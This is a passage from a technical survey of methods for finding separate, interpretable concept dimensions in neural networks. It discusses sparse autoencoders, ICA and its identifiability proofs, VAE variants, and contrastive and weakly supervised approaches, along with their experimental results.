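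*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* estimates, for each SAE feature, the probability that a similar one appears in an independently trained SAE. Stable features, those likely to recur, carried most of the information that mattered for reconstructing activations and for the model's predictions. Someone could therefore train several SAEs and rely mainly on the features that recur. But a feature that recurs in every run may still not be a single concept, because every run could make the same mistake.

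### Comparison with random dictionaries

Korznikov and colleagues tested SAEs on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features, each a random direction in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time. They gave each SAE the correct number of features and the correct sparsity. When all the features were equally common, three of the four types of SAE explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the true directions (a BatchTopK SAE found 3 of the 3,200). The fourth type, TopK, found 99.9% of them.

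They then made some features much more common than others, as in real models. All four types explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, and the others recovered 7% to 9%, almost all of them among the most common. Good reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that an SAE has found the right features, and rare concepts are especially easy to miss.

Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues compared fully trained SAEs with ones whose training they restricted. They fixed either the decoder or the encoder at random values and trained the rest. In a "soft-frozen" version, the decoder directions could move, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

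On activations from Gemma-2-2B, the handicapped SAEs came close to fully trained ones on several standard tests:

- For interpretability, one language model described each feature and another used the description to predict where the feature would be active. The handicapped SAEs scored 0.87 and the trained ones 0.90.
- For detecting a known concept with a single feature, the scores were 0.69 and 0.72.
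- For editing one fact about a subject without changing others, such as moving Paris to Japan while keeping its language French, they were 0.73 and 0.72.

These results are less damaging than they first appear, because the closest matches for interpretability and editing came from the soft-frozen SAEs, which aren't really random and could still learn a great deal. Their cosine limit of 0.8 lets each direction turn up to 37 degrees from its start, enough to reach a cosine of 0.6 with any chosen direction perpendicular to that start. Two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of only about 0.02.

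Fully frozen decoders are a fairer baseline. They explained 58% of the variance, compared with 85% for a trained SAE, and scored about 0.6 on editing, compared with about 0.73. But they detected concepts just as well, with both scoring 0.70 in one comparison. With more than 70,000 features to choose from, some will match a concept by chance, so the detection test is nearly useless as evidence that an SAE has learned the model's features. Korznikov and colleagues describe their findings as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict on SAEs themselves.

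### Training on differences

Another response is the sparse shift autoencoder (SSAE), which trains on the difference between the activations of two inputs instead of on single activations. It reconstructs this difference from as few features as possible. If two sentences differ only in tense, everything they share cancels, and the difference points along the direction for tense. An SSAE can separate tense from sentiment even if they are correlated in the data, as long as each sometimes changes without the other.

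SSAEs were among the best unsupervised methods at matching single features to concepts in Mueller and colleagues' experiments. These matches stayed stable as positive sentiment and science became more correlated. But steering still changed unrelated concepts, and average selectivity was between 0.29 and 0.50.

This was a hard test for SSAEs because the researchers paired sentences at random. When the four concepts are uncorrelated, two random sentences differ in about 2.4 of them on average, so few pairs isolated a single concept. Better pairs might give better results, but someone would have to find or write sentences that differ in only one or two ways, and they might not know which concepts the network uses.

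## Objectives that ask for independent dimensions

The methods in the last section all search a network after training has fixed its axes. A training objective can instead favour some axes from the start. The oldest proposal is to make the dimensions statistically independent, so that knowing one doesn't help you predict the others. This would give each concept its own dimension if concepts such as an object's position and colour vary independently and no other set of dimensions does. Whether this works depends on how the data mix the concepts.

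### Linear mixtures

Independent component analysis (ICA), one of the methods that Leemann and colleagues tried on finished networks, assumes that the data x are a linear mixture of independent sources s:

x = As

Here A is an unknown invertible matrix. The usual illustration is a room with several people talking and as many microphones, where each microphone records a different weighted sum of the voices. The goal of ICA is to recover the voices from the recordings alone.

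Removing all correlations from the data and rescaling every dimension to variance 1 leaves only a rotation to find, possibly with some signs flipped. The earlier rotated code shows how to use independence to find it. Suppose a and b are independent, and each is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1. The coordinates h₁ = (a + b)/√2 and h₂ = (a − b)/√2 are uncorrelated, but they aren't independent. If h₁ is √2, its largest value, a and b are both 1, so h₂ is 0. If h₁ is 0, h₂ can be anything from −√2 to √2. The pairs (a, b) fill a square, and the pairs (h₁, h₂) fill the same square rotated by 45 degrees, so that it stands on a corner.

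This fails when a and b follow independent bell curves of equal width, as Eastwood and Williams warned. How common a pair (a, b) is then depends only on a² + b², which equals h₁² + h₂².

Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, give a short proof that bell curves are the only obstacle, at least for smooth densities. With two sources it takes a few lines. Let x₁ and x₂ be the sources turned by an angle θ, so that s₁ = x₁cos θ + x₂sin θ and s₂ = −x₁sin θ + x₂cos θ. Write L₁ and L₂ for the logarithms of the sources' densities. If x₁ and x₂ are independent, the log density L₁(s₁) + L₂(s₂) must also be a function of x₁ plus a function of x₂. Its mixed second derivative is then zero everywhere:

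sin θ cos θ [L₁″(s₁) − L₂″(s₂)] = 0

If θ is a multiple of 90 degrees, the rotation only swaps or flips the sources. Otherwise, L₁″(s₁) must equal L₂″(s₂) for every combination of s₁ and s₂, so both must be the same constant. A log density with a constant second derivative is quadratic, so the density itself is a bell curve.

In 1994 Comon proved that independence determines any number of sources up to order, sign and scale if at most one of them follows a bell curve. *Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis for Discrete-Time and Continuous-Time Signals* (2021) traces this condition to a theorem of Darmois and Skitovich. By that theorem, if two weighted sums of independent variables are independent of each other, every variable that appears in both sums must follow a bell curve.

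In practice, ICA algorithms often look for the directions in which the data least resemble a bell curve, because sums of independent variables tend to resemble one more closely than the variables themselves do. One measure is excess kurtosis, which for a variable with mean 0 and variance 1 is E[X⁴] − 3. It is 0 for a bell curve and −1.2 for a variable spread evenly over an interval. Forré (2026), in *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis*, gives the kurtosis of a mixture of such sources whose squared weights add up to 1:

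kurt(Σⱼ wⱼsⱼ) = Σⱼ wⱼ⁴ kurt(sⱼ)

At 45 degrees both weights are 1/√2, so each fourth power is ¼ and the kurtosis goes from −1.2 to −0.6. Forré proves that the kurtosis is farthest from zero only along the axis of a source with the most extreme kurtosis.

Rare concepts stand out especially well because their kurtosis is high. If a concept is 1 for 5% of inputs, −1 for another 5% and 0 for the rest, its excess kurtosis is 7. If each of the two shares is one sixth instead, the excess kurtosis is 0, the same as for a bell curve. An algorithm that relies on kurtosis can't find that concept, but independence still identifies it because its distribution isn't a bell curve.

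Linear ICA can find the right axes without labels, but pictures are not linear mixtures of their concepts. For example, moving a ball across a picture doesn't add a growing amount of one fixed pattern to the pixels.

### Why nonlinear mixtures are different

With nonlinear mixtures, independent dimensions are far too easy to construct. Darmois gave a recipe in 1952. Take any two variables x₁ and x₂, keep x₁, and replace x₂ with

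g(x₁, x₂) = P(X₂ ≤ x₂ | X₁ = x₁)

Suppose x₁ is a person's height and x₂ is their weight. The new variable is the person's weight percentile among people of the same height. At every height these percentiles are spread evenly from 0 to 1, so the percentile is independent of height. Starting with weight instead gives a different independent pair: weight and the height percentile among people of the same weight. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021) points out that each ordering of the variables leads to another solution.

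The construction for making dimensions independent also works if the data is transformed first, so almost any mixture of concepts could be one of the independent dimensions. Assuming a particular distribution for the sources doesn't help, because each dimension can then be stretched to match it. Hyvärinen and Pajunen slightly generalised the construction in 1999. One way to rule out such mixtures is to use extra information, such as the order of frames in a video or pairs of related inputs.

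Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, formalized this problem as an impossibility theorem about disentanglement. Suppose z consists of two or more independent concepts and has a density. Then there are infinitely many invertible functions f such that f(z) has the same distribution as z, but changing any one concept changes every coordinate of f(z), except perhaps at a negligible set of points.

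The proof builds f in four steps:

1. Replace each concept with its percentile, which is spread evenly from 0 to 1.
2. Stretch each percentile into a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1.
3. Rotate the result with a matrix that has no zero entries. The bell curves are still independent, but each one now mixes all the concepts.
4. Undo steps 2 and 1, so that every coordinate gets back its original distribution.

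For the positive and formal sentences from earlier, take a = 0.5 and b = 0, with both concepts spread evenly from −1 to 1. Their percentiles are 0.75 and 0.5, which become 0.67 and 0 on the bell curves. The 45-degree rotation used earlier turns both values into 0.48, and the last step turns both into 0.37. Linear ICA could detect a plain rotation of this data because the rotation would turn the square that the data fills onto its corner. Here the stretching makes the data fill the original square evenly again, so the new code passes every test of independence that the original code passes.

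A decoder that first undoes f produces the same data from f(z) as the original decoder does from z. A method that uses only the data therefore can't determine which code is right. Locatello and colleagues conclude that learning disentangled representations without labels may still be possible in practice, but requires assumptions that restrict the model and are also true of the data.

### The variational autoencoder and its variants

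Most attempts to do this in the late 2010s used the variational autoencoder (VAE). A VAE is an autoencoder that adds noise to the latents of an input x before decoding them. For each latent j, the encoder computes a mean μⱼ and a standard deviation σⱼ. The latent zⱼ is a random draw from the bell curve with that mean and width, and the decoder works from these draws. Training minimises

−E[log p(x|z)] + β · KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

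The first term is the reconstruction error. The second uses the KL divergence, a measure of how much one distribution differs from another. It compares the encoder's distribution q(z|x) with a fixed prior p(z), usually independent bell curves with mean 0 and variance 1. For these choices,

KL = ½ Σⱼ (μⱼ² + σⱼ² − log σⱼ² − 1)

A latent with μⱼ = 0 and σⱼ = 1 for every input adds nothing to this term, but it is pure noise, so it carries no information. Reducing σⱼ to 0.1 makes the latent more precise but adds about 1.8 to the term. The KL term therefore penalizes information, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The original VAE has β = 1. The β-VAE, which Higgins and colleagues proposed in 2017, uses a larger β, so a latent must improve the reconstruction more to offset its penalty.

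Averaged over the data, the KL term splits in two:

E[KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))] = I(x; z) + KL(q(z) ‖ p(z))

I(x; z) is the mutual information between input and latents, and q(z) is the distribution of the latents over the whole dataset. Matching q(z) to the prior makes the latents independent. But a large β also penalises the information itself, which makes reconstructions worse. FactorVAE and β-TCVAE avoid this by adding a separate penalty on the total correlation,

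TC = KL(q(z) ‖ Πⱼ q(zⱼ))

which is zero only if the latents are independent. To estimate it, FactorVAE shuffles each latent separately across inputs, which destroys any dependence, and trains a second network to distinguish the shuffled codes from real ones.

| Method | Change to the VAE loss |
|---|---|
| β-VAE | Multiplies the KL term by β > 1 |
| AnnealedVAE | Penalises the distance between the KL term and a target C, and raises C during training |
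| FactorVAE and β-TCVAE | Add a penalty on the total correlation |
| DIP-VAE-I | Pushes the covariance matrix of the means μⱼ towards the identity |
| DIP-VAE-II | Does the same for the sampled latents zⱼ |

The idea behind AnnealedVAE is that a network with little capacity will first store the concept that most improves the reconstruction, and will take up others one at a time as the capacity grows. Lang, Rahman and Liu (2026), in *A Unified Latent Space Disentanglement VAE Framework with Robust Disentanglement Effectiveness Evaluation*, combine a target capacity with a total-correlation penalty:

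reconstruction error + β|KL − C| + γ · TC

They argue that a heavy penalty on information suits images because neighbouring pixels carry much of the same information. Tabular data has less repetition, so the same settings can discard something important, and a larger C may work better.

On paper, none of these losses chooses between rotated codes once the latents match the prior, because a rotation doesn't change the prior.

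### Why the latents often align anyway

VAEs nevertheless often learn latents that people can name, such as the direction in which a face is turned. In *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018) attribute this to the encoder's noise. Almost every VAE adds noise to each latent separately, so the noise has a diagonal covariance matrix. Researchers mostly chose this form because it is easy to compute, but it also gives the latents a privileged basis.

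To see how, let Jⱼ be the change in the decoded picture per unit change in latent j. Noise with variance σⱼ² in each latent adds roughly

Σⱼ σⱼ²‖Jⱼ‖²

to the reconstruction error. When the latents in use have little noise, the KL term depends on that noise mainly through −Σⱼ log σⱼ², and so through the product of the variances. The encoder can therefore make one latent more precise at no extra cost if it makes another less precise. With two latents and a product of 1, the best division of noise gives an error of 2‖J₁‖‖J₂‖.

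The vectors J₁ and J₂ are two sides of a parallelogram. Rotating the latents changes the lengths of the sides but not the area. The product of the lengths is never less than the area, and equals it only when the sides are perpendicular. Training therefore favours the rotation in which different latents change the picture in perpendicular directions.

Rolínek and colleagues illustrate this with J₁ = (4, −3, 5) and J₂ = (1, 1, −1). Their squared lengths are 50 and 3, so the error is 2√(50 × 3) ≈ 24.5. Rotating the latents by 45 degrees changes the squared lengths to 30.5 and 22.5, which raises the error to 52.4. In the original code, the network can keep the influential latent precise and allow more noise in the other. After the rotation, both latents matter about equally, so this no longer reduces the error much. The two original vectors aren't quite perpendicular, so a small rotation of the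 original code would lower the error from 24.5 to 23.2.

The best evidence for this explanation comes from a β-VAE whose encoder could correlate the noise between latents, which restores the symmetry. On dSprites, a dataset of simple shapes, it scored 0.12 on a version of the mutual information gap, while an ordinary β-VAE scored 0.33 and an autoencoder without noise scored 0.09. When the data were a flat square embedded in three dimensions, the ordinary β-VAE scored 0.99 and the other two each scored 0.71. A ReLU on the latents can also break the symmetry.

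Perpendicular effects on the picture are not the same as separate concepts, though, and 0.33 is still a low score. The alignment fails in several cases that follow from the mechanism:

- If two concepts change the picture equally strongly and in perpendicular directions, every rotation gives the same product of lengths, so the noise doesn't favour any of them.
- If the effects of two concepts overlap, as when moving an object and enlarging it alter many of the same pixels, the favoured latents are mixtures whose effects don't overlap.
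- If two concepts are correlated, the latents may follow the correlation instead. In the linear case a VAE finds the principal components, which for the earlier example of cows and grass are the sum and the difference.

Zietlow and colleagues reached the same general conclusion in 2021. *On Color Alignment in VAE Latent Spaces and Its Applications* (Santamaria, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Zietlow's group showed alignment separates the concepts only when the variation in the data matches those concepts.

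### Twelve thousand models

Locatello and colleagues also tested the six methods in the table above by training models on seven datasets of simple pictures whose concepts were known. Every model had the same architecture and ten latents. For each method they tried six strengths of the added penalty, with 50 random starts per strength, which gave more than 12,000 models.

No method was consistently the best. The method explained only 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the other 41% came from the random start. The random start mattered enough that a run with poor settings often beat one with good settings.

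Locatello and colleagues couldn't find a way to recognise the good runs without labels, which would have made the random start matter less. Neither the reconstruction error nor any part of the loss reliably predicted the scores. They also chose settings by their score on one random start, then compared a new run using those settings with a randomly chosen model. The new run did at least as well 80.7% of the time when the dataset and the score were the same. This fell to 59.3% on a different dataset, and to 54.9% when the score was different too, which is little better than chance.

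Rolínek and colleagues' work suggests that some of this randomness arises because the pressure towards alignment is real but too weak to succeed in every run. When they restarted the same β-VAE on dSprites, the runs whose latents had more nearly perpendicular effects on the picture also had higher disentanglement scores.

A stronger penalty generally reduced the total correlation of the sampled latents zⱼ but increased that of their means μⱼ, which people normally use as the representation. The exception was DIP-VAE-I, which penalises correlations between the means directly. One likely reason for the difference between samples and means is that noise hides the dependence. If a latent is almost pure noise, its samples are nearly independent of the other latents, even if the small changes in its mean closely follow another latent.

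Higher scores also didn't reliably bring the expected benefit of learning from fewer examples. Locatello and colleagues trained classifiers to recover the concepts from each representation and compared their accuracy after 100 examples with their accuracy after 10,000. They cautioned that few of their models were well disentangled, and they didn't test whether disentanglement made the models easier to explain. A longer version, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), adds that different scores sometimes identify different models as disentangled.

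The experiment is old and used small networks and artificial pictures, so we can infer little from it about later methods. But choosing a good run without labels is still a problem.

### Using jumps in the data

One newer approach assumes that the density of each concept has sudden jumps. It does not require the concepts to be independent, but it also does not recover their exact values. Suppose inputs where a is just below 0 are four times as common as inputs where a is just above 0, whatever the value of b. The density then jumps along the line a = 0, which is parallel to the axis of b. Rotating the code by 45 degrees makes this line diagonal. Each rotated coordinate then crosses the line at a value that depends on the other coordinate, so its own density changes only gradually.

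A smooth mixture with a smooth inverse can bend the line but can't remove the jump. If every concept has such jumps, they form a grid, and a network can be trained to find a code that straightens the bent grid. A 2024 theorem guarantees that such a code identifies which cell of the grid each input belongs to, up to the order and direction of the axes. It doesn't identify the position within the cell, so it recovers a rounded, or quantised, version of each concept, such as "red" instead of an exact shade. The theorem holds even if the concepts are correlated.

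The impossibility theorem doesn't contradict this, because its construction would need a function with kinks. In the example, the percentile of *a* rises four times as fast just below *a* = 0 as just above it, so the first step of the construction has a kink there. Allowing only smooth functions rules out the construction.

Barin Pacela, Ahuja and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Quantized Disentanglement*, turned this theory into a training penalty called Cliff. They estimate the density of the latents by replacing each data point with a small bell curve, which turns jumps into steep slopes, or cliffs. The penalty has three parts:

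- For each latent, it favours densities whose slope is concentrated in a few places.
- For each pair of latents, it pushes the cliffs along one to stay in the same places whatever the value of the other.
- It pushes each latent's distribution towards an even spread, since otherwise the network could make a cliff by shrinking all values to a point.

Comparing every pair makes the cost of the second part grow with the square of the number of latents.

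Cliff reached a mean correlation coefficient of 0.71 on pictures of two balls whose coordinates had such jumps. The next-best method, which only requires that the range of one latent doesn't depend on the others, reached 0.61. Adding Cliff to a β-VAE raised the disentanglement score D from 0.70 to 0.80 on Shapes3D, a set of computer-generated scenes with six known concepts.

Barin Pacela and colleagues trained Cliff on Shapes3D without labels, but they treated the random start as one of the settings and picked the start with the best D score, which requires labels. The result therefore shows that Cliff can find good codes, but someone with only unlabelled data would still not know which run to keep. It's also unclear how many real concepts have densities with sharp, aligned jumps.

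### Independence at a single point

ICA fits one set of latents to the whole dataset. *Disentanglement Beyond Generative Models with Riemannian ICA* (Cunningham, 2026) identifies only the directions that are independent near a particular input, so it can be used to study encoders that have no decoder and no global inverse.

The method needs an estimate of how common each input is and a way to measure distance between inputs. For a pretrained encoder, a natural distance is how much its output changes. If J(x) is the matrix of the encoder's derivatives at x, the squared length of a small step v is vᵀJ(x)ᵀJ(x)v. The shortest paths leaving an input under this distance serve as its local latents.

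If those latents are independent, the mixed second derivatives of their log density are zero, as in the proof for linear ICA. Cunningham requires this only at the input itself and calls this condition pointwise disentanglement. Distances can make the space curved, so Cunningham adds a correction for curvature to the matrix of second derivatives. The axes that make the corrected matrix diagonal are the directions of variation at that input.

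Such axes always exist, because a rotation can diagonalise any symmetric matrix. So finding them isn't evidence that the latents are independent even a short distance away, let alone that the latents are concepts. The axes also aren't unique if two of the diagonal entries are equal. A round Gaussian in flat space has equal entries in every direction, so the original Gaussian problem remains.

In tests on several curved surfaces, Riemannian ICA recovered the true sources, while whether ordinary ICA methods succeeded depended on the coordinates used to describe the data. Cunningham knew the sources, the distances and the density in all these tests. For photographs or text, someone would have to estimate the density first, so the method has not yet been shown to find concepts in a real encoder.

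### Colour in text-to-image models

Santamaria and colleagues studied VAEs used in practice. Modern text-to-image models generate a picture in the latent space of a VAE, which then decodes it into pixels. The latents form a grid over the picture, with several numbers, called channels, at each position. These VAEs are trained with a β of only about 0.000001, which prioritizes accurate reconstruction.

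Colour is a good test because its main directions of variation match concepts people recognise. Decorrelating the colours of natural scenes gives one axis for brightness, one from red to green and one from blue to yellow. Santamaria and colleagues added a constant to one latent channel at a time and decoded the result. In VAEs they trained with only three channels, one channel controlled brightness and the other two controlled the red-green and blue-yellow axes.

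The match disappeared in VAEs with more channels. In the VAEs of Stable Diffusion and FLUX, which have between 4 and 32 channels, a single channel usually changed a mixture of colours, and several channels could have similar effects. The channels also mixed colour with shape and texture. Small changes to a channel mainly affected colour, but larger ones also altered edges and textures.

A three-channel autoencoder without noise also aligned with the colour axes. The diagonal noise of a VAE can't explain that, so something else must also be able to favour these axes. It could be the architecture or the optimiser, but the experiment didn't test them.

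Santamaria and colleagues could recover the axes of colour afterwards, even when it was spread over many channels. They changed each channel by known amounts, measured how the colours of seven reference objects shifted, and found the three main directions of change. Steering the FLUX model along these directions raised its accuracy on one set of precisely specified colours to 81%, compared with 52% for the best earlier method. On a second set, it scored 43%, slightly below that method's 48%.

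## Objectives that use pairs, contexts or many tasks

The impossibility theorem shows that independence alone isn't enough to find the axes of a nonlinear mixture. A model can find them with extra information, even if nobody labels the concepts. This information might be the time of each sensor reading, pairs of video frames, or labels for many different tasks.

Some kinds of extra information guarantee that each learned dimension matches one concept, although the dimensions can come in any order and each can be rescaled or stretched separately. Other kinds guarantee only that each dimension is a linear mixture of the concepts, as in the rotated code for positive and formal sentences.

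### A known context for each input

Suppose every input x comes with a second observation u, such as a class label or the time of recording. Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, assume that the concepts are independent within each context u, but their distributions differ between contexts. They also assume that the same function turns concepts into data in every context, and that different settings of the concepts always produce different data.

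Their method, iVAE, is a VAE with a prior that depends on the context. It minimises

−E[log p(x|z)] + KL(q(z|x, u) ‖ p(z|u))

where p(z|u) is a product of one distribution per latent. A small network learns how these distributions change with u.

Two contexts are enough to see why this helps. In the first, a and b follow independent bell curves with variance 1, so the rotated coordinates h₁ = (a + b)/√2 and h₂ = (a − b)/√2 are also independent. In the second, the variance of a rises to 4 while that of b stays at 1. The covariance of h₁ and h₂ is then (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5, and their correlation is 0.6. So the rotated code, unlike the original, can't match a prior with independent latents in both contexts.

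If only the means of a and b changed, h₁ and h₂ would remain independent in every context, and nothing would favour the original axes. Khemakhem and colleagues prove that this ambiguity can't be removed when the concepts follow bell curves. When both means and variances change, their theorem guarantees that each concept is recovered, although the order may differ and each concept may be stretched separately. The theorem requires at least nk + 1 sufficiently different contexts, where n is the number of concepts and k is the number of parameters that change per concept. For example, five concepts with changing means and variances need at least 11 contexts.

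In a simulation with five concepts and 40 contexts, iVAE reached an MCC above 0.95, while an ordinary VAE, a β-VAE and a β-TCVAE failed to recover the concepts. The simulated data satisfied the theorem's assumptions, so the result shows only that the method can work when they hold. Photographs labelled "beach", for example, would violate them if sand and sea tended to appear together within that class.

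The published version also claimed a guarantee for discrete data. Khemakhem and colleagues later found an error in the proof and withdrew the claim, although their experiments suggest recovery may still be possible. The theorem therefore doesn't cover text, which reaches a language model as discrete tokens.

### Pairs that share some concepts

In *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, Locatello, Poole and colleagues (2020) train a model on pairs of pictures. Some concepts have the same value in both pictures, and the rest take new random values in the second. The training data doesn't indicate which concepts changed.

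Take two sentences that are equally formal but differ in how positive they are:

| | a (positive) | b (formal) | h₁ | h₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First sentence | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.42 | −0.14 |
| Second sentence | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.85 | 0.28 |

In the original code, b stays the same, but in the rotated code both coordinates rise by 0.42. If the sentences shared a and differed in b, h₁ and h₂ would change by equal amounts in opposite directions. So both rotated coordinates change whenever a pair differs in just one concept. A model that must keep one coordinate fixed in every pair can't use the rotated code.

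The same holds at any other angle θ that isn't a multiple of 90 degrees, because the coordinate a·cos θ + b·sin θ changes with both concepts. Pairs also rule out the stretched mixtures from the impossibility theorem, because changing any one concept in those mixtures changes every coordinate.

The guarantee is that the concepts can be recovered, except for their order and a separate stretching of each one. It assumes that the concepts are independent and continuous, and that the process generating the pictures is smooth and invertible. The number of concepts that change within a pair must be constant and known. For each concept, there must also be some chance that it is the only one left unchanged in both of two randomly chosen pairs. For instance, if horizontal and vertical position always changed together, the pairs couldn't be used to separate them.

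In practice the learner has to guess what changed. The Ada-GVAE method does this in four steps:

1. Encode both pictures, which gives two bell curves for each latent.
2. Measure the KL divergence δᵢ between the two curves for latent i.
3. Treat the latent as shared if δᵢ is below the midpoint between the smallest and largest divergences.
4. Replace the two curves of each shared latent with a curve that has their average mean and variance, then apply the β-VAE loss to both pictures.

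If the divergences are 0.1, 0.2 and 3, the midpoint between the smallest and largest is 1.55, so the method treats the first two latents as shared. Averaging then gives each shared latent the same value for both pictures. The method treats each coordinate separately, unlike a penalty on whole representations, and this gives the latents a privileged basis.

Locatello and colleagues trained 6,000 models on pairs from five datasets and compared them with 9,000 models trained without pairs. The models trained on pairs had consistently higher disentanglement scores (D), and results were better when fewer factors changed between the pictures in a pair. Setting β to 1 worked best in most cases, so the heavy penalties on information that earlier methods used were mostly unnecessary.

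The reconstruction error on pairs could also be used to identify good models without labels. No part of the loss had reliably done this for the unsupervised methods, which was one of their main practical problems. Models with a low error also tended to generalise better when the test pictures had a different bias from the training pictures. These tests measured prediction, not whether attribution or other explanations improved.

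When only one concept had changed, knowing which one helped further, but methods that relied on this information did worse if other concepts had changed too. *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees* (Shu, Chen and colleagues, 2019) analyses training with such annotations, including pairs matched on a concept and pairs ranked by one. Ada-GVAE doesn't need these annotations, but the experimenters used the known concepts to build its pairs, even for the one dataset of five that contains real photographs, of a robot arm. Someone with an ordinary collection of photographs would have to find suitable pairs another way.

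### Contrastive learning

Contrastive learning gets its pairs easily, by altering a picture or taking nearby video frames. But its usual loss compares whole representations, so rotating them all in the same way doesn't change the loss. In *Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process*, Zimmermann, Sharma and colleagues (2021) work out what contrastive learning can still recover.

They assume that the concept values z are spread evenly over a sphere, and that the values z̃ of a related picture cluster symmetrically around z, with density proportional to exp(κ z·z̃). Given unlimited unrelated pictures, minimising the InfoNCE loss means matching this density with the network's version, exp(f(x)·f(x̃)/τ), where τ is a constant. A perfect match preserves every dot product up to a common factor. Only rotations, reflections and an overall change of scale do that, so the network recovers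 a linear mixture of the concepts but not their axes.

A different measure of similarity can fix the axes. Suppose the probability of a related pair falls with the sum of absolute changes, |Δa| + |Δb|, and the loss uses the same distance. Changing a by 1 gives a distance of 1. After a 45-degree rotation, the same change is 0.71 in each coordinate, so the distance becomes 1.41 and the rotated code no longer matches the pairs. With the usual straight-line distance, the change would have a distance of 1 in both codes.

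Zimmermann and colleagues prove that training with such distances recovers the concepts up to order, sign and scale. The proof requires that the concept values be evenly distributed over a convex region, such as a box, and that the loss use the same distance that determines how likely two values are to be paired.

The theory was tested on 250,000 rendered images of an object under a spotlight, with ten known concepts for position, rotation, colour and lighting.

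| Pairs | Space and similarity that the network used | R² of linear readouts | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small random changes to the concepts | Box, straight-line distance | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| The same | Unbounded space, straight-line distance | 0.96 | 0.55 |
| The same | Sphere, dot product | 0.66 | 0.42 |
| Altered copies of a picture | Sphere, dot product | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The concepts were almost equally easy to read linearly from the first two networks, but only the first network gave each concept its own dimension. The theorem for straight-line distance doesn't guarantee separate dimensions. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that the box fixed the axes, since a rotated box no longer fits inside the original. Linear ICA uses the same effect to detect that a square has been rotated onto its corner.

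The setup in the last row is the closest to ordinary practice, and its network failed to recover even a good linear mixture. Zimmermann and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the altered copies and the pairs the loss assumes. Training on recoloured copies also rewards the network for ignoring colour, which probably matters because three of the ten concepts are colours.

Results on natural video were more encouraging. Zimmermann and colleagues trained networks on silhouettes of pedestrians from driving videos, using nearby frames as pairs. With frames 0.05 seconds apart, networks trained with a loss based on absolute changes reached an MCC of 0.77, compared with 0.58 for a loss based on straight-line distance. At 0.15 seconds, the figures were 0.79 and 0.60. Most properties of a silhouette hardly change between nearby frames, so the first loss fits the data better. The movement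 in these videos is real, but silhouettes leave out most of what makes a street scene complicated.

Some contrastive methods, such as BYOL, don't use unrelated pictures. *An Empirical Study on Disentanglement of Negative-free Contrastive Learning* (2022) examined BYOL on simple shapes. Many of its dimensions carried information about a single concept, but others mixed several or carried almost nothing. Picking out the clean dimensions required knowing the true concepts. The study also found that a 1,000-dimensional network with random weights scored 61.4 on the FactorVAE score, a common disentanglement measure, close to many trained VAEs with ten latents. Scores designed for small representations can therefore make a wide one look much cleaner than it is.

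### Ordinary classification

Class labels can play the role of pairs, since two pictures in the same class usually have something in common. Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process*, prove a guarantee for standard classifiers. The last layer gives class c the score w_c·f(x), and training minimises the cross-entropy loss

−log [ exp(β w_c·f(x)) / Σⱼ exp(β wⱼ·f(x)) ]

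where c is the correct class.

Their theorem assumes that each class has a centre v_c on a sphere of concept values and that its members form a round cloud around that centre, with density proportional to exp(κ v_c·z). If the classes are equally common, the true log-odds of class c against class j are κ(v_c − vⱼ)·z. A perfect classifier has to reproduce them:

β(w_c − wⱼ)·f(x) = κ(v_c − vⱼ)·z

Every pair of classes gives a linear equation connecting the representation f(x) to the concepts z. With n dimensions and at least n + 1 classes whose centres are suitably spread out, these equations make f(x) a linear function of z. But they don't fix the axes, because the last layer's weights can compensate for any invertible mixing of f(x).

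In simulations, R² was 0.998 with five dimensions and 0.82 with 20. With five dimensions, it fell to 0.66 when the members of each class were very close together, probably because the data then included few values between the classes.

Reizinger and colleagues also trained a network to classify objects in photographs of a robot arm. Linear readouts of its representation predicted the object's two position coordinates with correlations of 0.83 and 0.71, although the network was never given position labels. For readouts of the raw pixels, the correlations were 0.14 and 0.44.

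They then examined two classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Linear readouts did better than chance at detecting most of the properties that human annotators had marked, such as shape and texture. They could also detect some properties, including brightness, in untrained networks. None of these experiments tested whether a property had its own dimension, so they are evidence only that the properties can be recovered linearly.

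### Many tasks that each need few concepts

In *Synergies between Disentanglement and Sparsity*, Lachapelle, Deleu and colleagues (2022) train one encoder for many tasks, each with its own linear predictor. If the tasks vary enough, accurate predictions alone determine the concepts up to a linear map. To give each concept its own dimension, they also assume that each task depends on only a few concepts, and they train each predictor to use only a few dimensions.

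The next table gives the weights that a predictor needs for three tasks.

| Task | Weights on a and b | Weights on h₁ and h₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Predict 2a | 2, 0 | 1.41, 1.41 |
| Predict a + b | 1, 1 | 1.41, 0 |
| Predict a + 3b | 1, 3 | 2.83, −1.41 |

For the first task, the original code needs one dimension and the rotated code needs two, so a limit on the number of dimensions favours the original code. An ordinary penalty on squared weights would not, because the squared weights add up to 4 in both cases.

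The second task favours the rotated code. If many tasks depended on exactly a + b, training would give that sum its own dimension. The theorem rules this out by requiring the weights to vary, so that tasks using both concepts combine them in different proportions, as the third task does. It also requires that, for each concept, the tasks that don't use it cover all the other concepts between them. Under these conditions and with infinitely many tasks, the encoder recovers the concepts up to order and scale. The concepts may be correlated, which is an advantage over methods that require them to be independent.

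Limiting the number of dimensions directly is hard to optimise, so Lachapelle and colleagues use a penalty. For each task, they find the predictor W that minimises

average of −log p(y | W f(x)) + λ Σⱼ ‖Wⱼ‖

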